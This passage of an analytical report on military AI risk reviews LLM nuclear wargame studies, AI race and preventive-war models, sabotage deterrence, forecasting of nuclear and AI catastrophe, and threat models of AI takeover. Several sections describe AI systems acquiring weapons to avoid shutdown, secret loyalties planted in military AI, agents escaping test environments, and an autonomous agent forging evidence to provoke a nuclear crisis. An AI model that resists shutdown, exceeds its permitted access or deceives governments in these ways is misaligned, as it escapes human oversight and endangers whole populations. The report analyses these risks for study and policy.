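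Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They gave some countries ambitions to change the world order, which makes conflict more likely, and the models they used are now several generations old. However, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 later models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1.

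### Payne's nuclear crises

The most alarming figure comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In 95 percent of its 21 simulated games, at least one side crossed Payne's threshold for using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself.

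On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the software replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident, and only the player who made the move knew it was unintended.

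The models reached all-out nuclear war only three times. In two of these cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action that an accident then escalated, and in the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. But no model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's play a great deal. In games without a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold 17 percent of the time and never won. In games with one, it crossed the threshold every time and won three-quarters of them. Payne suggests that safety training had made the model reluctant to escalate but had not ruled escalation out. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

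The game's rules help to explain the results. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A player who conceded therefore lost ground almost automatically. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count civilian deaths. A model that used nuclear weapons may therefore have been showing skill at a game that rewards escalation, rather than disregard for the people killed.

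The 95 percent figure may also overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne counted every action at or above the tactical threshold, including a threat of strategic nuclear attack. In one game, Claude explained its choice of that threat by describing it as "staying below actual nuclear use".

### How the rules change the rate

Two studies from August show how much the results depend on the set-up. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision, the last move of a board game between two invented countries. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and a launch would win the game at once, with no possibility of retaliation. The prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs, even when its side was going to win anyway.

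Other models held back more often, and small changes to the prompt made a large difference. Touchent kept the situation the same, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 already winning, and varied the prompt's language and instructions. The model launched in 40 percent of runs with the English prompt and in none with a Japanese translation. When the English prompt also told it to write all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93 percent. When that prompt instead told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent.

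*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions much closer to those a government might ask. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on nuclear escalation. In one, conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal during a war. The questions put real countries in the leading role, and models chose from a fixed list of responses. Eight models answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total.

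Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose to threaten nuclear use more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers. They chose a threat or an attack most often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers on average) and least often when advising the United States (about 10 percent).

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies of 2026, so its results show the effect of the rules most clearly.

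| Study | GPT-5.2's situation | Rate of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advises a real nuclear power, with five options | Under 0.01% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Leads a nuclear power over many turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with deadline | The same, but with a time limit | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Makes one last move, with no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

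The results differ partly because Payne counted whole games, in which a model has many chances to escalate, while the other studies counted single decisions. A player with a 10 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so at least once in 88 percent of 20-turn games, if the turns were independent. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because Touchent's figure is also for a single decision and is about ten thousand times higher than the one from Jensen's group.

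The models often answered the same question differently. Jensen and colleagues found that all five of a model's answers agreed for only 43 percent of the questions on escalation. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once, so a staff officer who repeated a question could get different advice on whether to make a nuclear threat.

### How the models compare with people

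A model's high rate of escalation means little unless we know how people would act under the same rules. Payne had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers. The best comparison is still the Taiwan wargame, which Lamparth and colleagues ran both with human players and with three OpenAI models simulating teams of experts.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the humans to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI-enabled weapon find targets automatically. Payne summarises the study as finding the models "significantly more aggressive" than people, but these results don't support so strong a claim.

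Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese boats, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. Describing all the simulated players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change what the models did. The simulated discussions were implausibly harmonious, whereas real teams with such members would presumably argue.

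This comparison can't settle the nuclear question, because the game had no nuclear option and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Older work gives some reason for concern, because early US military wargames produced more nuclear use when the military replaced human players with computer models. Rivera and colleagues suggest that language models may have a similar bias because scholars have written more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, but nobody has tested this explanation.

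### Why a rate in a game is not a probability of war

Experiments with people show most simply why hypothetical choices can't be read as probabilities of real ones. In the survey that Slovic and Lin described, about three in ten Americans preferred a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to a longer ground war. This doesn't mean that a war with Iran has a 30 percent chance of turning nuclear. Respondents don't have to live with the consequences of their choice, and no leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

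The same goes for language models, with more steps in between. For a model's advice to cause a nuclear war, a serious crisis has to occur, the leader's staff has to ask the model what to do, the model has to recommend a strike, and a leader who would otherwise have refused has to follow the recommendation. Suppose such a crisis occurs once in ten years, staff consult the model in half of these crises, and one leader in a hundred who would otherwise have refused follows a recommendation to strike. If the model recommends a strike 2 percent of the time, the yearly chance of war from this cause is 1 in 100,000. If it recommends one 95 percent of the time, the chance is about 1 in 2,100.

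These inputs are invented, but they show that the wargames measure only one of the four quantities. The other three could each be wrong by a factor of ten or more. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) states that its main aim is not to show that models behave like human leaders or states.

The games also test a different failure from this spring's, in which an analyst's chatbot got a fact wrong and people decided what to do. In the games, the players receive accurate descriptions of the crisis and make the decisions themselves. A model that never recommends nuclear use in Jensen's scenarios could still give an analyst the wrong information about a ship's cargo.

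The wargames are better evidence on narrower questions. They show that a model that seems restrained under one set of rules can be extremely aggressive under another, so a military can't establish that a system is safe by testing it once. They also give armed forces a reason not to let models act on their own in a crisis, though no nuclear power says it intends to allow this.

### What would be stronger evidence

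The most useful evidence would come from comparing intelligence reports that analysts wrote with AI to similar reports that they wrote without it. Auditors could take a random sample of the AI-assisted reports and a similar sample of the others, check both against the original sources, and count the serious errors. If 1 in 1,000 ordinary reports contained a dangerous falsehood and AI doubled that rate, the auditors would need more than 20,000 reports of each kind to detect the difference reliably. An armed force that has adopted chatbots on the Pentagon's scale could probably supply that many, although it might not publish the result.

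An experiment could measure how much officials defer to a machine. Researchers would put serving officers and former ministers through a simulated crisis, randomly assigning them no advice, advice from a human or advice from a model. Some of the advice would be wrong, and some teams would have an independent source to check it against. If teams with a model acted on false warnings no more often than the others, the case for escalation through automation bias would be considerably weaker. If they did so twice as often even with the independent source, the main safeguard in most routes to nuclear war would look unreliable.

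Better wargames would also help. Jensen and colleagues recommend asking human experts the same questions as the models and testing complete systems, with the instructions, documents and tools that an armed force would give them. Researchers could also rerun Payne's games with rules under which both sides lose heavily once either uses a nuclear weapon. If the models still used nuclear weapons in most games, the original rules would no longer adequately explain that behavior.

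## Assessing the dangers that depend on much stronger AI

The Chinese ship incident and the wargames involved existing AI, but some of the gravest warnings about military AI concern systems that nobody has built yet, namely superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match skilled people at most intellectual tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China to build such systems has three dangers: a rival might win, the race might cause a war, and humanity might lose control of the AI. Other researchers worry that a small group or an AI system could seize power with automated forces, or that an AI agent could provoke two nuclear states into fighting.

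Nobody can test these predictions on today's systems, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models and history.

### How racing could make AI less safe

If whoever builds very powerful AI first gains a great deal, and precautions take time, each competitor has a reason to skip a few precautions to get ahead. Its rivals do the same, and the winner may be less careful than any of them wanted.

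Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this argument into a model with five variables:

- **Teams (n):** the number of competitors.
- **Capability (c):** each team's skill at building AI, a random number between 0 and µ.
- **Safety (s):** the precautions a team chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
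- **Enmity (e):** how much a team minds losing. It values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- **Importance of capability (µ):** when µ is high, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by taking risks.

The model finds the Nash equilibrium, the levels of safety at which no team would gain by changing its own level alone.

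For example, two states might have enmity of 1 and µ of 1, with neither knowing its own capability or its rival's. If one state cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Each extra win is worth s, the state's safety level, so the state gains 0.01 × s. But it already had an even chance of winning, and those wins are now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, so it loses 0.005. Cutting safety therefore benefits a state as long as s is above one half. Both states cut to that level, and the chance of a disaster is 50 percent.

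If both states know that one has a capability of 0.8 and the other 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.3, equal to its lead. The other state would have to abandon every precaution to match it, and winning that way would mean certain disaster. If the leader were any more careful, its rival could overtake it while keeping some precautions. The leader therefore accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. The average chance over all possible pairs of capabilities is 67 percent.

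To show what would help, the table uses the same formulas to compare this case with one in which enmity is halved and another in which precautions slow a team down half as much (equivalent to doubling µ).

| What each state knows | Original case | Half the enmity | Precautions cost half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 33% |
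| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

The model assumes that a team without precautions causes a disaster, so its percentages are useful for comparing scenarios, not as forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger is lowest when competitors don't know how they compare, since a state that learns it is behind, or barely ahead, has more reason to take risks. Extra competitors usually add to the danger too. Having five teams instead of two raises the 50 percent in the original case to 80 percent.

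An obvious objection to the 2013 model is that governments fear disasters as well as rivals. In that model, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory, although human extinction surely would be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the harm from a catastrophe can exceed any benefit a state could win. States in this model either pause, which is safe, or race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

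In a simplified version, two equally capable states value victory at 1, defeat at 0 and a catastrophe at −C. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory later, for an expected value of 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses is certain to win the race, but a 15% chance of catastrophe reduces its expected value to 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing alone is therefore better only if C is below about 2.3. A government that thinks catastrophe is three times as bad as victory is good would keep to a mutual pause rather than race.

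But if the rival races anyway, the 15 percent risk exists whatever the government does, so it may as well try to win. In a nuclear standoff, the prospect of a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. But in the AGI race modeled in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), waiting doesn't make catastrophe any less likely, so even extreme fear of catastrophe doesn't change what a state does. The two models differ mainly on whether one state's restraint can lead to the other's. Where it can, Roussel and colleagues describe the situation as a problem of trust, because both states prefer a mutual pause but each fears that the other will cheat. They think the room for a pause is limited now but growing.

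Whether the race exists is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues write that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, in which case an American rush to build it first could start the race.

Aligning AI would probably reduce the danger of a race more than preventing war would, provided that the method does not slow projects much. In the table, halving the slowdown from precautions always reduces the danger at least as much as halving enmity, and reduces it much more when each state knows only its own capability. A method that delayed a project by a year would help less, because a government in a hurry might not use it. Better relations between the rivals would then matter more, because each would be less afraid of losing.

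### Why a state might attack first

A state that expects to lose the race could also try to stop it by force. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, considers a period in which AI automates research and technology advances much faster than today. One danger is that no peaceful arrangement would remain in every state's interest. Another is that one would exist but leaders would not find it in time, because they misunderstood the changing situation.

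The reasoning draws on a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon. War is wasteful, so two rational states should prefer a deal that reflects who would probably win. They may still fight if each has secret information about its own strength, or if one of them can't credibly promise to keep the deal. Advanced AI could make both problems worse. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not the software running inside it. And a country that gained overwhelming power could break its earlier promises, and no one could punish it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance that a country would gain such power by developing superintelligence alone at more than 50 percent, based on personal judgement rather than a model.

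Whether a state that is behind in AI would gain by attacking the leader depends on how much it trusts the leader and how destructive war would be. In a hypothetical case, two equally strong states share something worth 100. War today would give each an even chance of taking everything, but each would lose 20 in the fighting whoever wins, so war is worth 30 to either side. The state that is behind can expect 50 from peace if the leader keeps a promise to share power, and nothing if the leader breaks it. It therefore does better by attacking if it thinks the chance that the leader will keep the promise is below 60 percent. If each side would lose 45 in the fighting, that threshold falls to 10 percent. If each would lose more than 50, as they might in a nuclear war, attacking never makes sense.

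Preventive war between nuclear powers would therefore make sense to a government only if it believed either that domination by its rival would be about as bad as nuclear war, or that it could destroy the rival's AI project without causing a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would be persuaded. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a strike might fail to eliminate the project. It is also hard to picture the United States or China risking nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis to keep a rival from gaining an advantage, and clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself could make a leader more willing to take that risk again. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, since Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced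 chips.

The idea of an attack has already reached Washington's policy debate. In August the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), on how AGI could affect competition with China. According to an AI-generated summary, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), the report suggested military strikes on Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching AGI first. A think tank's suggestion isn't government policy, but it makes the scenario less fanciful. Data centres have also become targets in ordinary war. In March, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though its aim was not to prevent superintelligence.

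### Deterrence through threatened sabotage

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed turning this temptation to attack into a form of deterrence. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States would watch each other's AI projects for signs of a bid for dominance, especially large numbers of AI systems designing their successors without human help. A rival would respond first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. If every state expected this, none would have much reason to start such a project.

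*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for sabotage, including the Allies' attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. However, the United States and China could each retaliate with nuclear weapons, which neither Germany nor Iran could do.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that states would lack clear limits and could not easily see what a rival was doing or who had sabotaged a project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that clear limits are hard to set because AI systems take over research gradually, so no single step obviously justifies an attack. Supporters of MAIM hope that the threat will persuade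 states to admit inspectors, but a state needs some of the information inspectors would provide before it can make a convincing threat.

MIRI also argues that sabotage would delay a project rather than end it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. A company whose training run is corrupted can resume from an earlier saved copy. A short delay may not deter a government that thinks world domination is at stake, so its rival would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily.

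Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these problems come from racing to superintelligence and would exist even without their proposal. In their view, agreed steps of escalation are safer than sudden attacks by frightened governments. They cite projections that self-improving AI would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also deny that deterrence requires precise limits. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would lead to nuclear retaliation, and nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

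The reply is fairly persuasive about vague limits, but less so about what happens when the milder measures fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that better security could make AI projects very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on threats to fire missiles at a nuclear power. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead propose making the AI industry more resilient, which would reduce what an attacker could gain.

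Preventing war would do more than aligning AI to remove this danger. A government may fear a rival's AI even when it works well and obeys the rival, as in the invented case of the bombed data centres. Alignment would remove one motive for attack, the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI and harm everyone. Alignment would also help if the AI refused to let its owner dominate other countries, but those countries would need a way to check this before they relied on it.

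### Coups without soldiers

Automated forces could also change who is able to seize power inside a country. Plotters have usually needed many people to obey them, and any of those people might refuse. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Soldiers aren't a reliable safeguard, however, since Chinese troops had fired on protesters in Beijing two years earlier.

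*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to the leader instead of the law. Someone involved in building military AI could give it a secret loyalty, which might go unnoticed until the coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might oppose them.

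Both democracies and dictatorships might be vulnerable. Cotton-Barratt suggests elected leaders could come to believe that elections would no longer decide their future. A dictator who needed no human support would also have less reason to avoid a nuclear war, which would normally be extremely unpopular.

One objection is that automated armies still need people to repair the drones, load the ammunition and run the power stations, and most of Ukraine's drones still have human pilots. But mechanics have less opportunity than soldiers to refuse to take part in a coup, because they may not know what the drones will do after leaving the depot. A government could also design its systems to refuse unlawful orders, or to require approval from several authorities before acting within the country. Such systems might resist a coup more reliably than frightened conscripts, but governments may not build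 in these safeguards, and a leader who controlled the software could remove them.

A coup in one country would not be a global catastrophe unless it led to mass killing in other regions. It could be an existential catastrophe if the group behind it used superintelligence to take over the world and make its rule permanent, but that requires a much larger advantage than taking over a capital city does.

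Neither preventing war nor aligning AI with its operators would do much to prevent a coup. Peace might reduce the pressure to automate, but a government can build automated police without a foreign enemy. Aligning AI with whoever gives the orders would help the plotter. Aligning it with the law would be more useful, if courts and legislators could verify that alignment.

### When the AI system seizes the weapons

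The same forces could serve a misaligned AI instead of a human plotter. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a self-improving AI with worldwide goals would come into conflict with others with different goals. Its creators could switch it off, governments could attack it, and other teams could build a competing AI. Whatever its final goal, it would have a reason to acquire the means to defeat these opponents. They think this applies even to an AI that wants to help people, because it may have to protect people from other AIs.

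Turchin and Denkenberger doubt the common assumption that the first superintelligence would be so far ahead that it could win without much violence. They argue that rivals may not be far behind. If 1,000 teams succeeded at random times over one year, the second would typically follow the first by about eight hours. An early system with only a small advantage over governments or other AIs might fight a destructive war, or threaten a catastrophe to make people obey. A system that cooperated with an army could have an advantage at this stage, since the army would supply it with weapons and protect it.

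Their argument depends on the system having very broad goals. An AI whose only goal is to finish today's supply schedule has little reason to conquer anyone. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has also argued that an AI would be unlikely to build its own army, because people would notice. He thinks it would more likely take over existing nuclear weapons or make something small, such as a biological weapon. If so, the risk depends more on whether powerful AI is connected to existing weapons than on whether it could run a weapons factory.

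A conflict might also begin without either side wanting one. Rendall and colleagues describe a situation in which people fear that an AI will become too strong to stop, while the AI plans for the chance that they will shut it down. Each side could then have a reason to act first, much like two states with vulnerable missiles. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, likewise expects agreement to be difficult, partly because people cannot easily measure an AI's capabilities or understand how it works.

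Aligning AI would do more to stop this danger than preventing war would. The danger could arise in peacetime, and military restraint would not be enough if the system could obtain weapons without an army's help. Under the sorting rule, a simpler remedy for a weaker system would be not to give it the weapons. States would find this easier in peacetime, because they would be less afraid of an enemy whose forces reacted faster.

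### An AI agent that provokes a nuclear war

An AI agent might not need weapons to start a war. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) considers a future agent that earns enough to pay for its own computing power and keeps running without human help. Such an agent would be hard to shut down because it would not depend on one company's computers. Organisations had disclosed earlier in 2026 that AI agents had left their test environments.

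In catalytic escalation, the third party usually expects to gain from the conflict, and Panda describes how an AI agent might gain. In one scenario, two nuclear states are trying to regulate computing power that the agent needs. A crisis between them would distract them or end their cooperation, so the agent would benefit from creating one. It wouldn't need to have nuclear war as a goal or be connected to any nuclear system.

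The agent could use ordinary methods. It might spend years posing online as an independent analyst of one country's missiles, publishing accurate work that journalists cite and a rival's intelligence service follows. Then, during a crisis, it would publish false evidence that the country had moved warheads to a forward base. It could also pay a militia to attack across a disputed border, or forge messages between the two governments. Even if investigators discovered the agent, a frightened government might suspect that its enemy controlled it.

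A small attack by a human group has already caused a crisis between nuclear states. In December 2001, gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan, and the two countries kept hundreds of thousands of soldiers near their border for months, but they didn't go to war. The case supports the early steps in Panda's scenario but suggests that the later ones are far from certain.

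A nuclear war could destroy the data centres and power supplies the agent needed, so it would be unlikely to try to start one. But it could, like a human plotter, create a crisis that got out of hand. A false report about warheads would also have to survive checks by other analysts, some with AI tools just as good. Panda concedes that this scenario assumes a government that doesn't make good use of such tools.

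Alignment would reduce the number of AI agents that tried to start a nuclear war, and Panda expects reasonably well-aligned agents not to aim for one. But a single badly aligned agent, or one that somebody had released on purpose, would be enough. Measures that directly prevent war between nuclear states would therefore reduce the risk more. Only a handful of pairs of states could fight a nuclear war, and a trusted hotline or an independent source of warning would also protect them against terrorists and ordinary mistakes.

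### If AI spreads slowly and stays under control

All of these arguments look weaker to people who expect AI to develop like earlier technologies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that organisations need years or decades to adapt to a new invention, however capable it is, and that people can keep control of AI with fairly ordinary methods, such as restricting what a system may do and monitoring it. Rendall and colleagues report a similar point from sceptics, that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production. Rendall and colleagues add that AI agents already have a crucial role in building AI. Progress inside AI companies could therefore be rapid even if the rest of the economy changed slowly.

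Slow adoption would weaken the case for preventive war most. If a lead in AI took ten years to become a lead in weapons, a rival would have time to copy the technology, steal it or develop countermeasures. Slow adoption would also make racing less attractive, because falling behind would be less dangerous. But a government that mistakenly feared sudden defeat could still rush an AI project or launch an attack.

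Slow adoption would do less to prevent coups. A country could automate its army over thirty years and still end up with forces that obey one person, and a plotter would want a controllable army. Slow adoption also wouldn't protect anyone from an agent like the one Panda describes, which could operate while most businesses had barely changed. Reliable control would help against such an agent and remove most of the danger that a misaligned system will seize weapons.

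The general argument may also fit armed forces poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, partly because so much of it is secret. Hegseth's orders to speed up the US military's use of commercial models are meant to remove the delays their argument relies on.

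## Estimating the probability and comparing it with misalignment and accidents

AI has never helped cause a war that killed millions of people, so nobody can calculate the chance of such a war by counting past cases. Analysts have to start from the chance of a great-power or nuclear war and judge how much AI changes it. They estimate the starting figure from past wars, near misses, forecasting tournaments and expert surveys.

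### Base rates of great-power war

Between 1815 and 1953, great powers fought each other in about eight wars: the Crimean War, the European wars that began in 1859, 1866 and 1870, the Russo-Japanese War, the two world wars and the Korean War. Two of these are debatable, because Japan in 1904 and China in 1950 were only arguably great powers. Eight wars in 138 years gives a base rate of nearly 6 percent a year. At that rate, there would have been only about a 1 percent chance of the 73 years without a great power war since then. Great powers have probably become more cautious, perhaps because of nuclear weapons, and if so, the old rate is a poor guide to the future.

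A base rate for nuclear war is harder to choose. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament most often put the base rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, because the bombs of 1945 killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team noted that the choice of base rate could change an estimate tenfold or more.

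Some forecasters used the "rule of three". If something hasn't happened in n years, one can be 95 percent confident that its yearly chance is below 3/n. For the 81 years since 1945, that limit is 3.7 percent. A yearly chance of 10 percent is therefore very unlikely, but the record is consistent with both 1 percent and 0.01 percent.

Even this limit may be too reassuring. If a nuclear war had ended civilisation, nobody would be left to count it, so anyone who checks the historical record will always find no such war. Founders Pledge compares these observers to the winners of a coin-flipping contest, whose wins are little evidence about the coin. It adds that this objection is weaker for wars that would leave most of humanity alive.

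The past is an even worse guide to the risks from AI. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, and argue that nobody has yet imagined some of the harms AI could do. They propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. Counting past wars gives a rough starting figure for the probability of great-power conflict, but estimating AI's effect on it requires another method.

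### Models built from false alarms and near misses

Another method multiplies how often dangerous incidents happen by the chance that one of them leads to war. If an incident as serious as Petrov's false alarm happens once in ten years, and 1 in 100 such incidents would lead to nuclear war, the yearly chance of nuclear war is 0.1 percent. If 1 in 10 would, it is 1 percent. Founders Pledge cites an estimate of this kind by Martin Hellman, who used past crises to estimate a yearly chance of around 1 percent, with bounds of 0.1 and 10 percent.

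This method is useful for judging military AI because it shows where AI would enter the calculation. Software could change the number of false alarms or how readily officers believe them. But the chance that an incident leads to war is a matter of judgement. Petrov's decision could be evidence that people are a reliable safeguard, or that the world depended on one man's scepticism. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament tried to list the near misses and give each a probability, but others objected that governments may still be keeping some incidents secret.

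In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests, about nuclear launches by a state that wrongly believes it is under attack. AI could contribute very directly to this kind of launch. The median specialist put the chance of one by 2030 at 1.3 percent, 13 times the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.1 percent.

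Models with more steps have more room for error. On a forum, two critics signing as Peter and Josh asked whether anyone had validated such methods for rare events. They also objected to initially assuming that every possible outcome is equally likely, because the answer then depends on how the forecaster lists the outcomes. For example, a forecaster who divides "the war stays in Ukraine" into four outcomes will make a large nuclear war look improbable before considering any evidence.

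### Forecasting tournaments

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams, and had incentives to be accurate and to persuade each other. A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10 percent of humanity died within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent.

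*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other during four months of discussion. An outsider also can't settle the disagreement by trusting the group that forecasts better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Skill at such short-term questions may not carry over to forecasts for 2100.

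A forecasting tournament gives a probability for a precisely defined event, which may differ from the event a reader has in mind. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reported professional forecasters' median estimates that the United States and China would put neural networks into nuclear command and control by 2028, which were 20 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. But these estimates covered only adoption that would become public by 2038. One forecaster thought China had a 70 percent chance of doing it but only a 15 percent chance of being found out, which gives a combined probability of about 11 percent. Quoting that figure as the forecaster's estimate of Chinese adoption would understate it by a factor of more than six.

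### The leading estimates

The table gives median forecasts from the 2022 tournament and two later studies. The 2022 expert figures for each risk come from specialists in that risk, so different people produced the nuclear and AI figures.

| Outcome | Forecasters | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies, by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 4% | 2.1% |
| | Experts, 2022 | 8% | 12% |
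| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| | Experts, 2022 | 0.55% | 3% |
| More than 10 million deaths, by 2045 | Superforecasters, 2024 | 1% | – |
| | Experts, 2024 | 5% | – |
| More than 10% of humanity dies, by 2100 | Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | – | 2% |
| | Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | – | 10% |

The 2024 figures come from Williams and colleagues, whose typical respondent spent nine hours on the questions. The middle half of the specialists' answers still ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent. The specialists' median is equivalent to about 0.24 percent a year, and the superforecasters' to about 0.05 percent. Founders Pledge combined a range of estimates into a much higher figure, 0.99 percent a year, but that figure covers any nuclear war, including small ones.

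Older surveys also produced higher figures. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security specialists was a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but this is weak evidence against the estimate, since an event with a 20 percent chance usually doesn't happen.

Earlier published estimates of the probability that nuclear war will cause extinction or a comparably final outcome within roughly a century range from 0.005 percent to about 1.6 percent, a more than 300-fold difference. Much of the disagreement in the tournament concerned nuclear winter. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, rejects the existential label, saying people use it "carelessly".

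The newest AI forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed the institute's panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent in the slow scenario, where AI remains a capable assistant, and at 1 percent in the rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

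In the rapid scenario, experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming part of every route to catastrophe. They may therefore have counted some nuclear wars as AI catastrophes, in which case adding their figure to a separate nuclear estimate would count those wars twice.

### Expert surveys and who answers them

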